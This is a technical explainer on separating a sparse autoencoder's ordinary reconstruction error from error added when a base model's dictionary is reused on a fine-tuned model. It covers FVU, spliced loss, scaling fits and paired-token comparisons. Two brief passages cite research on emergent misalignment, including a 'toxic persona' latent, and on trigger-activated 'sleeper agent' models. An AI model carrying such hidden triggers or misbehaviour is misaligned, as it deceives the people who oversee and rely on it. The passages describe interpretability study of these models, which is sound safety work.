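# Separating a Sparse Autoencoder's Ordinary Error from Error Caused by Fine-Tuning

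## Sparse autoencoders, reconstruction error and fine-tuned models

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that approximates the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Interpretability researchers train sparse autoencoders in the hope that each direction will match a concept the model uses. They typically train one on a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and then often run it unchanged on a fine-tuned copy of that model, such as a chat assistant. The approximation misses some of the activity even on the base model, so error on the fine-tuned copy is hard to interpret. Fine-tuning may have created something the autoencoder cannot express, or the error may just be the kind that also occurs on the base model.

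The source model is the model whose activations were used to train the autoencoder, and the target model is its fine-tuned version. The autoencoder is often called a "dictionary" because it holds a fixed set of directions.

### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model with 36 layers, each vector has 4,096 numbers. A layer mostly adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector works as a running sum, called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. This makes it a natural place to put an autoencoder, but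 small errors introduced there can greatly affect the later layers.

The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything alone. The working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept (a "feature") corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that any activation is a sum of a few such directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A model can use more directions than it has dimensions if the directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on it. Because of the overlap, reading off one direction also picks up a little of the others, but this interference stays small while few features are present at once.

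The hypothesis is a useful approximation but probably not the whole truth. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites reasons to doubt its strict form, including that Mistral and Llama models have circular representations, which take up two dimensions and don't reduce to a single direction.

### The autoencoder and its equations

In the notation of Engels and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder takes an activation x and computes

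z = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Sae(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc gives x one score for each unit of the dictionary, and the activation function σ sets most of those scores to zero. The result, z, is a long list with few nonzero entries. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each nonzero entry by its unit's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to a constant vector b_dec. The dictionary has many more units than the activation has coordinates. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public release of autoencoders for the Qwen models, uses about 65,000 units for Qwen3-8B's 4,096-coordinate activations, with 50 or 100 units active on any token.

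Lieberum and colleagues call these units "latents" and use "feature" only for the concepts the language model itself represents. Older papers use "feature" for both. The distinction matters here because the difficulty arises when a model has a feature for which the dictionary has no latent.

Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

‖x − Sae(x)‖² + S(z)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared coordinates and S is a penalty that discourages the use of many latents. Designs differ in σ and S. The early recipe uses a ReLU, which zeroes negative scores, and an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' strengths. This keeps the list short, but it also pushes every strength towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and had the encoder keep only the k largest scores, a design with the name TopK.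 JumpReLU, the design behind Gemma Scope, gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes any score below it, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

With TopK, exactly k latents fire on every token in any model, while with L1 or JumpReLU the number varies. If a JumpReLU dictionary fits a second model poorly, it may fire more latents while its error hardly changes. A TopK dictionary can't fire more latents, so the poor fit increases its error instead. The count of active latents is therefore uninformative with TopK, and Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) set the average count aside for this reason when they ran one TopK dictionary over several fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*.

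### Measuring what is missing

The reconstruction error is the vector

e = x − Sae(x)

The reconstruction error has as many coordinates as the activation, so it has a direction as well as a size. Researchers call the error on the source model "dark matter", but "ordinary error" is a plainer name.

Averaging ‖e‖² over many tokens gives the mean squared error. That number is awkward to compare across models or layers, since the typical size of activations can differ by orders of magnitude from one place to another. Most papers therefore divide by the variance of the activations and report the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

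FVU = mean ‖x − Sae(x)‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 is no better than returning the average activation every time. Alongside it goes L0, the average number of active latents per token, because any dictionary can lower its error by using more of them.

In an example with invented numbers, activations have three coordinates and the dictionary has four latents, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −0.6, 0.8). The constants are zero, and the encoder scores each latent by the dot product of the activation with that latent's direction. For x = (4, 2, 1), the scores are 4, 2, 1 and −0.4. A TopK dictionary with k = 2 keeps the 4 and the 2, so L0 is 2. It returns (4, 2, 0), which leaves an error e = (0, 0, 1) with squared length 1. If the average activation is (1, 1, 1), the squared distance from x to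 the average is 3² + 1² + 0² = 10, so the FVU for this token is 1/10, or 10%. A JumpReLU dictionary with the same directions and every threshold at 0.5 also keeps the third latent's score of 1, so the error is zero and L0 is 3.

Over a real dataset the two averages come first and the division afterwards, so tokens and directions with large variance dominate the result. This can go badly wrong. Many language models produce "massive activations", enormous values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, and these can put up to 99.9% of all variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the score accordingly. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

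FVU = w × FVU(along it) + (1 − w) × FVU(everything else)

A dictionary reconstructs the one huge direction almost perfectly, so that direction adds almost nothing to the reported FVU. The score therefore understates the error on everything else by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), where w is the direction's share of the total variance. One set of dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. A very low FVU is therefore a reason to check whether a few directions hold most of the variance.

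FVU also doesn't measure whether the missing part matters to the model. To test that, researchers replace the activation at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, run the later layers on it, and record how much the cross-entropy loss for next-token prediction increases. This increase is called the spliced loss or "delta loss". Some papers convert it into a percentage of "loss recovered", taking as the zero point the loss when the activation is removed entirely. Gao and colleagues warned against this, because removing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Their largest dictionary for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss on that scale, but the spliced model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

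### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on narrower material. To make a chat model, developers usually train the base model on examples of instructions and good responses, then apply reinforcement learning from human preferences. They also usually use a template of special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Chen and colleagues did much lighter fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They trained 0.37% of the parameters for 29 steps on function-calling examples. Even a change that small shifts activations, because whatever an early layer adds to the running sum reaches every later layer.

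It is less clear what the shift consists of. Chen and colleagues summarise earlier mechanistic studies as mostly finding that fine-tuning reuses circuitry the pretrained model already had, though the findings for reinforcement learning are less settled. They also measured which pairs of latents, one at layer 14 and one at layer 22, fire strongly together, and compared the 10,000 strongest links before and after fine-tuning. On a scale where 0 means the same links and 1 means none in common, the fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base. Two runs of the same fine-tuning that differed only in random seed were 0.034 to 0.038 from each other, so a fair amount of the movement may reflect the particular run rather than what the model learned from the training data.

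### Why researchers reuse the source dictionary

The obvious reason to reuse a base model's autoencoder on a fine-tuned model is the compute needed to train a new one. For the 2024 Gemma Scope release of more than 400 autoencoders, Lieberum and colleagues used over a fifth as much compute as it took to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Nobody repeats that for every fine-tuned variant of a model. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which extends the method to language models that generate text by diffusion, tests reuse because of the expense of training an autoencoder for each instruction-tuned model. The selection of models in public releases also leads to reuse. Six of the seven models that *Qwen-Scope* covers are base models, so anyone working with a tuned version of those six has to borrow the base model's autoencoders.

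There is also a scientific reason to use the same dictionary for both models, which would apply even if training were free. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) defines model diffing as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. This study needs a common set of latents for describing both models. With a shared dictionary, latent number 500 has the same direction in each model, so a researcher can check whether it fires more after fine-tuning. Latents in two separately trained dictionaries don't match up this way. Earlier work, which Delisle and Tan cite, found that only about 30% of latents recur between two training runs on the same model and data.

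OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studies "emergent misalignment", in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice starts to behave badly in general. The researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, because they hypothesised that the representations crucial for generalisation form during pretraining. They then reused it on the chat version of GPT-4o, before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their activity rose. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, controlled the misbehaviour, since adding its direction to the original model caused misalignment and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. The method worked because the dictionary already contained the relevant direction. If fine-tuning had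 built the behaviour from a direction the dictionary lacked, the ranking could have missed it, and its trace would have gone into e.

Some researchers adapt or train dictionaries for the fine-tuned model instead of reusing the base model's unchanged. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) start from the base model's dictionaries and train them a little further on chat conversations, which takes less training than starting from scratch. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains directly on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models because they are closer to what people deploy. Both approaches help interpret the target model but don't explain what the base model's dictionary was missing.

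### Thirty per cent and thirty-five

Suppose, with invented figures again, that a dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained on its source model and 35% on the target. The 30% is ordinary error. The further five points are a candidate for excess error, meaning error on the target beyond what the dictionary makes on the source for the same tokens. They are only a candidate because a good many things could produce them:

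- The text may differ. If the 30% comes from web pages and the 35% from chat transcripts, the dictionary might have done just as badly on chat transcripts with the source model.
- The error may not have grown at all. FVU is a ratio, and if the target's activations vary less, the same squared error takes up a larger share. A fall in variance of one seventh is enough to turn 30% into 35%.
- A handful of tokens, such as the first in a sequence or the markers of the chat template, may carry nearly all of the increase.
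- Features the source already had may now fire more strongly, or in greater numbers than a TopK dictionary can keep.
- Whatever the dictionary was already failing to capture on the source may simply be larger in the target.
- Any fine-tuning run of that size, on any data, might move the error by about as much.
- The target may use a direction that the source did not use and that the dictionary cannot build from its usual number of latents. This is a new feature in the strict sense.

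Several of these could be true at once. The five points are also a net change, so the dictionary could have improved on many tokens and become much worse on a few.

Researchers who have measured such gaps disagree on how to interpret them. Lieberum and colleagues' base-model dictionaries looked worse on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 when measured by FVU than by spliced loss. They guessed that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features but also adds some new, chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) also found a gap on chat models, but in their account fine-tuning recombines concepts the base model already had by changing when and how strongly they activate, and new features are not needed to explain why the old dictionary still works as well as it does.

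## Why a dictionary leaves error on its own model

Even on its source model and on text like its training text, a dictionary often leaves a fifth or more of the variance unexplained. This ordinary error has several causes, and most of them can produce more error on a target model even if that model has no new features.

Engels and colleagues sort the causes with a simple model of an activation. They treat it as a sum of features plus a remainder that no short sum of directions can describe:

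x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ + Dense(x)

Each y is a feature's direction and each w is its strength on the token, which is usually zero. A dictionary with m latents learns, at best, the m most common features, and it gets their directions and strengths slightly wrong. The error is then

e = (features m + 1 to n) + Introduced(x) + Dense(x)

where Introduced(x) is the mistake on the features that do have latents. The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, but the other two may not. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers can only estimate these terms.

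### Features too rare to get a latent

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains why width matters by treating training as a problem of allocating latents. In its simplest case, a feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength, and one latent can represent it. A feature without a latent adds error in proportion to how often it occurs, so the best use of N latents is to cover the N most frequent features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), the total error from the features without latents is proportional to N^−α. With α = 0.5, for example, halving this error takes four times as many latents.

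A dictionary can cover fewer features than its width suggests. Some latents stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens, and they cite an earlier dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In their own experiments, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest dictionary with them. Even among live latents, some of those that a larger dictionary adds only split a feature the smaller one already had into finer versions, according to earlier work that Engels and colleagues cite.

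### The sparsity limit and the encoder

A dictionary makes small errors even on features that have their own latents. The easiest case to work through is shrinkage, which the L1 penalty causes. Suppose one latent represents a feature of strength x, and training minimises (x − a)² + 2λa, where a is the latent's strength and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at a = x − λ, so the latent falls short by λ whenever it fires, and it doesn't fire at all for a feature weaker than λ.

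*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) tests the prediction on a dictionary for GPT-2 small. The training penalty implied a shortfall of about 2.32 along each active latent's direction, and the measured median was 2.38.

TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries don't push feature strengths down in this way, but their sparsity limit still removes weak features from the sum. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU, were about 10% shorter than the activations. Scaling every activation down by 10% would produce a squared error of only 1% of its squared length. A reconstruction can also be 10% too short without any shrinkage, if it leaves out features that are at right angles to the rest and hold 19% of the squared length.

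The encoder adds error because it scores every latent separately, in one pass. Take two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and an activation of exactly (1, 0). If the encoder scores by dot product, the latents get 1 and 0.8. With both active, the reconstruction is (1.64, 0.48), although the first latent alone would reconstruct the activation exactly. Training can reduce this double counting by giving the encoder different weights from the decoder. But Dorrell shows that a single pass generally matches the best possible code only in special cases, such as when all the directions are at right angles, which is impossible with more latents than dimensions. The added error seems small in practice, since a slower search over the same directions lowered FVU by only 3 to 5% in tests by Engels and colleagues.

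### Dense and curved structure

The remaining term, Dense(x), covers whatever a sum of a few directions fits badly. This could be noise spread over every dimension, or a feature with a curved shape, such as the circular representations found in some language models.

In a worked example (not from any paper), a dictionary represents a circle of radius 1 with n latents at equal angles, and only one fires at a time, at the strength that minimizes the error. The mean squared error is about 5% of the squared radius with 8 latents and about 1.3% with 16, and adding more never brings it to zero. Two active latents could reconstruct every point exactly, because the circle lies in a plane, but the circle would then use two of the limited number of latents that can be active at once.

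Michaud and colleagues saw the same tendency when they trained small ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The loss kept falling as more latents covered the circle, each active on a smaller arc, and the gains stopped only after dozens of latents. This could leave fewer latents for rare features. In one simulation, a single common feature of this kind used so many of a dictionary's 100 million latents that the dictionary learned only 3 million features. It isn't clear that this happens in real models. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the gains stopped early, and the researchers leave open which case is closer to a language model.

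### How much a wider dictionary helps

Missing features explain only part of the error, which would otherwise keep falling towards zero as dictionaries grew. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that a power law fitted their GPT-4 dictionaries much better with a constant added, a floor that extra width doesn't remove. They hadn't expected one, and suggested unstructured noise as a possible cause. In their fit, the floor is an FVU of e^(−1.32) × k^(−0.085), where k is the number of active latents, or about 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.18 for k = 128. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

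Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, choosing those with about 60 active latents per token:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

where W is the number of latents. Putting widths into the formula gives these values:

| Latents | Part that falls with width | Total FVU | Constant's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 thousand | 0.125 | 0.31 | 60% |
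| 65 thousand | 0.081 | 0.27 | 70% |
| 262 thousand | 0.052 | 0.24 | 78% |
| 1 million | 0.033 | 0.22 | 85% |

A dictionary 64 times as wide therefore removes less than a third of the error. Reducing the error to 0.20 would take about 16 million latents if the curve continued that far. The constant is extrapolated from dictionaries of at most a million latents, so it may not be accurate to three decimal places.

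Both fits come from a single layer. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, extended the work to all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries. They measured squared error relative to the activation's squared length. In the 9B model, this relative error rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle, dipped, and then jumped at the very end. More active latents lowered the whole profile without changing its shape, and the profile was nearly the same on two different text collections. Widening the dictionary helped more at some layers than at others.

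The researchers attribute this error to curvature. A dictionary approximates each activation with a sum of a few directions. Such sums form a flat space, which can match a curved set of activations only near the point where the two touch, and the mismatch grows with the curvature. Across the 42 layers of the 9B model, a measure of curvature predicted 87% of the variation in how fast error falls with dictionary width, when tested on layers held out from the fit. Curvature rises with depth in a real network, so the researchers also trained dictionaries on 150 artificial datasets whose geometry they could vary freely. In these datasets, the number of independent ways the data could vary mostly determined how quickly error fell as latents were added, while curvature better predicted the error left at the largest width. Dictionaries reconstructed the perfectly flat datasets almost without error.

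The evidence for a curvature floor in real models is weaker. The floors ranked as predicted, but only six layers had enough different widths to estimate one. The amount of training also differed between widths in the released dictionaries, which could affect the curves. The variation between layers is well established, though, so an error of 0.25 can be ordinary at one layer and unusual at another.

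### Predicting the error on a single token

The error varies widely around this average from token to token, and the variation is regular. Engels and colleagues ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They kept only tokens after position 200, because earlier tokens are easier to reconstruct and would have mixed an effect of position into the results. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their predictors on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

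The first predictor was a linear probe, a single direction a chosen so that its dot product with the activation comes as close as possible to the squared length of the error:

a · x ≈ ‖e‖²

The researchers' summary says the probe explained 70 to 95% of the variance in squared error across the dictionaries. Their layer-by-layer results are below that range in the first few layers and fall steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, including activation length, the number of active latents, the model's loss and token identity, did much worse at most depths. In the first few layers, however, token identity beat the probe.

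A linear function can predict the squared length of the error if much of the error consists of missing features that are nearly at right angles to one another. Suppose the dictionary has no latents for two such features, and that one always has strength 3 when present and the other strength 2. If a is 3 times the first direction plus 2 times the second, the probe returns the squared error, which is 3 × 3 = 9 when only the first feature is present and 9 + 4 = 13 when both are. The prediction is less exact when the features vary in strength or when some of the error isn't a sum of features. The probe did somewhat worse on wider and sparser dictionaries, which fits this account because fewer of the missing features remain in their error.

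The second predictor was the error of a smaller dictionary. The researchers took pairs of dictionaries with between 16 thousand and a million latents, all at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each pair, they multiplied the smaller dictionary's squared error on each token by a single constant and compared the result with the larger one's error. The match was close, though it weakened as the difference in width grew. Small dictionaries and much larger ones mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly.

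Some tokens are hard for every dictionary at that layer to reconstruct, so a high error on one token doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning changed anything. A researcher who ranks a target model's tokens by error will probably find many of these hard tokens at the top. These experiments didn't include any fine-tuned models, but light fine-tuning seems unlikely to greatly change which tokens are hard.

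### What an optimal dictionary can leave behind

The size of the error is weak evidence of whether the dictionary suits the activations. Dorrell analyzes theoretically what the error can look like if training has succeeded, assuming a dictionary with an L1 penalty, non-negative latent strengths and an ideal encoder. At an optimum, no small change to any latent's strength can lower the loss, and this limits which patterns can remain in the error.

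Pick a direction u in the error. Let s be the amount of error along u on each token, minus its average, and let σ² be the variance of s. For every latent d, with direction w_d, the condition is

λ × min(s) ≤ −σ² × cos(w_d, u) ≤ λ × max(s)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and the minimum and maximum are over only those tokens where latent d is off. In words, a leftover pattern that is large and points in a similar direction to a latent must also vary a good deal on the tokens where that latent is inactive.

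The sparsity penalty can keep a pattern in the dictionary's error. Training could absorb some of the leftover pattern by adding a little of s to the latent's activity. But activity can't go below zero, so if s varies where the latent is off, the latent has to switch on for some of those tokens, which increases the penalty. If s is constant wherever the latent is off, the change doesn't have this effect, and a small step in one direction or the other almost always lowers the loss.

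Dorrell's example is a dictionary with a latent for "dog" and none for "labrador". Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1 and that the labrador pattern has strength 1 on 1% of tokens. Then s is 0.99 on those tokens and −0.01 on all others, and σ² is about 0.0099. Because all labradors are dogs, s is −0.01 wherever the dog latent is off. Its minimum and maximum there are equal, so only a cosine of about 0.10 satisfies the condition. At any other angle, including a right angle, the dictionary can improve by mixing some of "labrador" into its dog latent. Suppose instead that some of the labrador tokens are about Labrador, the region of Canada, and the dog latent is off for them. The maximum rises to 0.99, any cosine up to about 0.10 is allowed, and the pattern can stay in the error.

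Dorrell tested this on real dictionaries by calculating the penalty needed for the 50 largest error directions to pass against every latent, then dividing it by the penalty actually used. A ratio of 1 or less is a pass. The dictionaries came from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and were trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They passed easily on their own training data and on English, French and German Wikipedia, with ratios of 0.19 to 0.35. The ratios were 0.45 to 0.81 on the Pile and 1.0 to 1.9 on computer code. The failures on code came from latents that mostly fire on formatting and stray bytes in web text but fire on indentation in code.

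A companion condition on pairs of latents rules out a latent that fires only when another one is firing. Among 14 million pairs, Dorrell found no violations on the training data but some on French, German and code. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". It fires so often on French Wikipedia that ordinary grammar latents never fire without it.

Both conditions take little compute to check, and Dorrell suggests using them to detect when a dictionary no longer fits its data. Their use as a warning sign for a target model is untested, since the tests so far cover only other datasets and other layers of the same GPT-2 model, not fine-tuned models. The results from other layers are also discouraging for the error condition. When the layer-8 dictionary ran on layer 4, its FVU rose from 0.14 to 0.77, yet it still passed with a ratio of 0.78. It failed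 at layer 10, but its FVU there was 1.38, worse than returning the average activation, so FVU alone would have revealed the poor fit.

The pair condition detected the move to layer 4, with 146 violations. There were 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and only 3 at layer 10, so the count doesn't track the error closely. Of the 22 at layer 6, 18 involved the same latent, which had started firing on every token near the beginning of a passage. A violation of this kind shows that an old latent is behaving differently, which can happen without any new feature.

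A fair test on a fine-tuned model would run the source and the target on the same text and look for violations that appear only on the target. Even then, a pass would not be very reassuring, because fine-tuning could easily create a new feature that satisfies the error condition. The condition allows patterns that occur independently of the existing latents and barely overlap with their directions.

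## Measuring excess error against the source model

The obvious way to estimate excess error is to measure the dictionary's error on the source model, measure it again on the target, and subtract. The subtraction relies on a short argument:

1. Error on the source model measures the dictionary's ordinary error.
2. That error would be the same on the target if fine-tuning had taught the model nothing new.
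3. So the surplus comes from fine-tuning.

Some researchers don't measure the error on the source model. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reuses Gemma dictionaries on MedGemma-4B, a medical model. To pass the transfer test, the dictionaries had to explain at least 95% of the variance on medical and general prompts, and they did, with FVUs of 0.28% and 0.26%. But a fixed threshold can't show whether fine-tuning added any error. If the FVU on the source model were 0.1%, the error would have nearly tripled and the dictionaries would still have passed. Massive activations may also explain why the FVUs are so low.

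The source measurement is necessary, but it is the right baseline only if the text and the number of active latents match, because ordinary error depends on both. Using it also assumes that ordinary error would stay the same in the target. That is harder to check, because it concerns the target without whatever it learned, a model that doesn't exist.

Fine-tuning may reduce ordinary error. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries trained on fine-tuned models had much lower error than those trained on base models, with fewer active latents. The researchers tested each dictionary on its own validation set, so easier text may explain part of the difference. If fine-tuning makes activations easier to reconstruct, a new feature could add error while ordinary error falls, and the subtraction might show no change.

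### Comparing errors on identical tokens

A dictionary's error can change noticeably with the text, even when the model stays the same. When Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on several parts of the Pile, splicing in the dictionaries raised the model's loss least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a collection of multilingual parliamentary proceedings. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B left 22.4% of the variance unexplained on held-out text similar to their training data and 24.1% on Wikipedia articles.

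Running both models on identical tokens removes this problem. Each token then has two activations, x_S from the source and x_T from the target, and the same dictionary leaves two errors:

e_S = x_S − Sae(x_S)

e_T = x_T − Sae(x_T)

Writing e_T as e_S plus a change and expanding the square gives

‖e_T‖² − ‖e_S‖² = 2 e_S · (e_T − e_S) + ‖e_T − e_S‖²

The left side is the excess error on that token. On the right, the cross term 2 e_S · (e_T − e_S) is positive when the change adds to the existing error and negative when it cancels some of it. The last term is the squared size of the change, which can't be negative.

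Three invented cases show why the excess alone can mislead. In each, the source error has length 10.

| What fine-tuning does | e_S | e_T | Cross term | Squared size of change | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the old error 5% longer | (10, 0) | (10.5, 0) | 10 | 0.25 | 10.25 |
| Adds a small error at a right angle | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Replaces much of the old error | (10, 0) | (6, 8) | −80 | 80 | 0 |

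In the last row, the two errors have equal length, so comparing squared error shows no difference, even though most of the target's error lies in a direction absent from the source's error. This could happen if fine-tuning removed one feature the dictionary lacks and added another it also lacks.

In the other two rows, the baseline is large. Lengthening the old error by 5% produces ten times as much excess as adding the new direction, although the change is half as long. The new direction raises squared error from 100 to 101. If it occurs on 1% of tokens, the average rises from 100 to 100.01, which would raise an FVU of 30% to 30.003%. Measuring average error therefore works much better for detecting growth in what the dictionary already missed than for detecting something small and new.

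For this reason it makes sense to report the averages of the cross term and of ‖e_T − e_S‖² separately. If the change in error is unrelated to the old error, the cross term averages about zero and the average excess is about equal to the average squared size of the change. A large negative cross term means that new error has replaced old error. A large ‖e_T − e_S‖² doesn't prove there is a new feature, because a latent that was just above its threshold on the source can fall just below it on the target, and the error then jumps although the activation has barely moved.

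Pairing also reduces noise, because some tokens are hard to reconstruct in any model. Suppose squared error has standard deviation σ across tokens in both models and correlation ρ between them. The difference in squared error on one token then has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), compared with 2σ² if each model were run on separate tokens. If ρ is 0.95, pairing gives the same precision as using 20 times as many unpaired tokens.

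Both models must receive identical tokens, including the chat template's markers. A base model can process these markers, but it may have seen them rarely or never, so its error on them may not be a useful baseline. Running both models with and without the template shows how much the excess error depends on the markers.

### Changes in scale and in the number of latents

Even on identical tokens, the target's activations may be longer or more spread out. If every activation grew by 10% and the dictionary's reconstruction grew with it, the mean squared error would rise by 21% while FVU stayed the same. Mean squared error is FVU multiplied by the variance V, so the change splits into two parts:

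change in MSE = FVU_S × (V_T − V_S) + V_T × (FVU_T − FVU_S)

The first part is the error that the larger variance would add if the fit were equally good, and the second is the error from a worse fit. Both are worth reporting.

Dictionaries respond differently to changes in activation scale. If a TopK dictionary has no constant vectors, its reconstruction scales by the same factor as the activation, because all the scores grow together and the same k latents are selected. With JumpReLU, longer activations push more scores over the fixed thresholds. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the mean of each activation's coordinates and scaling the result to length 1 before running the dictionary or computing errors.

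To test the effect of scale, Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the activations of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to the same average length as the base model's and ran the base model's dictionaries on them. Fewer latents fired, but the trade-off between error and sparsity became very slightly worse. So a difference in overall scale doesn't seem to explain the error on that model.

Papers also define the denominator differently. *DLM-Scope* divides the squared error by the average squared length of the activations, without first subtracting their mean. That denominator equals the variance plus the squared length of the average activation. If those two terms are equal, the reported error is half the FVU. Fine-tuning that shifts the average activation can therefore change the score even if the error and the variance stay the same.

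Unless the dictionary uses TopK, more latents can be active on the target than on the source, and this can also hide excess error. Delisle and Tan measured two released dictionaries of the same width at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One had 42 active latents per token and an FVU of 24.5%, and the other had about 82 and an FVU of 20.6%. Roughly doubling the number of active latents lowered FVU by about four points, which is about as much as fine-tuning might add.

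A simple way to match L0 (not taken from any paper) is to keep only the k strongest latents on every token in both models, repeat this for several values of k, and compare the two curves of error against k. The dictionary wasn't trained with this rule, so its error will probably be somewhat higher than usual, but the same rule applies to both models.

### Two models and two kinds of text

Identical tokens still leave a choice of which text to use. Web pages resemble the dictionary's training data but may not trigger anything the target learned. Chat transcripts may trigger it but are unfamiliar to the dictionary. Measuring both models on both kinds of text separates the effects. Writing F(model, text) for the FVU of the unchanged source dictionary,

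data shift = F(source, chat) − F(source, web)

model shift = F(target, chat) − F(source, chat)

The model shift on web text is F(target, web) − F(source, web). If it is as large as the shift on chat text, fine-tuning has changed activations in general. If the shift is much larger on chat text, the excess error is concentrated on the kind of text the target was tuned for, where a feature learned for chat is most likely to appear.

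Anthropic researchers, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, use the same grid to study "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly when a trigger appears. They fine-tune the dictionary in two stages instead of holding it fixed. One route introduces the sleeper data first and then the sleeper model, and the other reverses the order. Comparing the routes matters because the effect attributed to the model can depend on which text it runs on.

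A fifth measurement is the error of a target-trained dictionary of the same size on the target model. It shows how low the error can go there, which gives a rough check on whether the target's ordinary error is similar to the source's.

Galichin and colleagues made four of these five measurements on six pairs of base and chat models: Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B. In each model they chose layers at about 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth. They trained TopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active, on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a collection of mostly web text. For chat text they used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations between people and chatbots. The table gives their typical results as changes from the source model's results on pretraining text.

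| | Pretraining text | Chat text |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | starting point | about 5 points higher |
| Target model | not reported | about 7 to 8 points higher |

The paper gives these as percentages of FVU, which most likely means percentage points. If so, changing the text added about 5 points and changing the model added another 2 to 3. A researcher who compared the base model on web text with the chat model on chat text would find a difference of 7 to 8 points, about two thirds of it due to the change of text rather than to fine-tuning.

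The comparison lacks an FVU for the chat model on pretraining text, so we can't tell whether the 2 to 3 points are specific to conversation or occur on any text. Galichin and colleagues ran the chat models on SlimPajama in a separate test of feature drift, but they used only tokens where the two models' activations differed a good deal, and they divided the error by the distance between those activations. Their result is therefore not an FVU and can't supply the missing value.

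The source dictionaries had about 9 points more error on the chat models than target-trained dictionaries did. This is slightly more than the 7 or 8 points by which their error on the chat models exceeded their error on the source models, so the target-trained dictionaries must have fitted chat activations a little better than the source dictionaries fitted their own. The target-trained dictionaries used only 0.5 billion training tokens, a quarter as many as the source dictionaries, and more training might have widened the gap. But they were also trained on chat text, so the 9 points include the effects of both the new text and the new model and can't all count as excess error.

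*DLM-Scope* compares a source dictionary, trained on the base version of the diffusion language model Dream-7B, with one trained on the instruction-tuned version using identical settings. On the tuned model, the two dictionaries gave nearly the same results at five of six layers. At the deepest layer, the source dictionary raised the loss much more when the model was responding to instructions.

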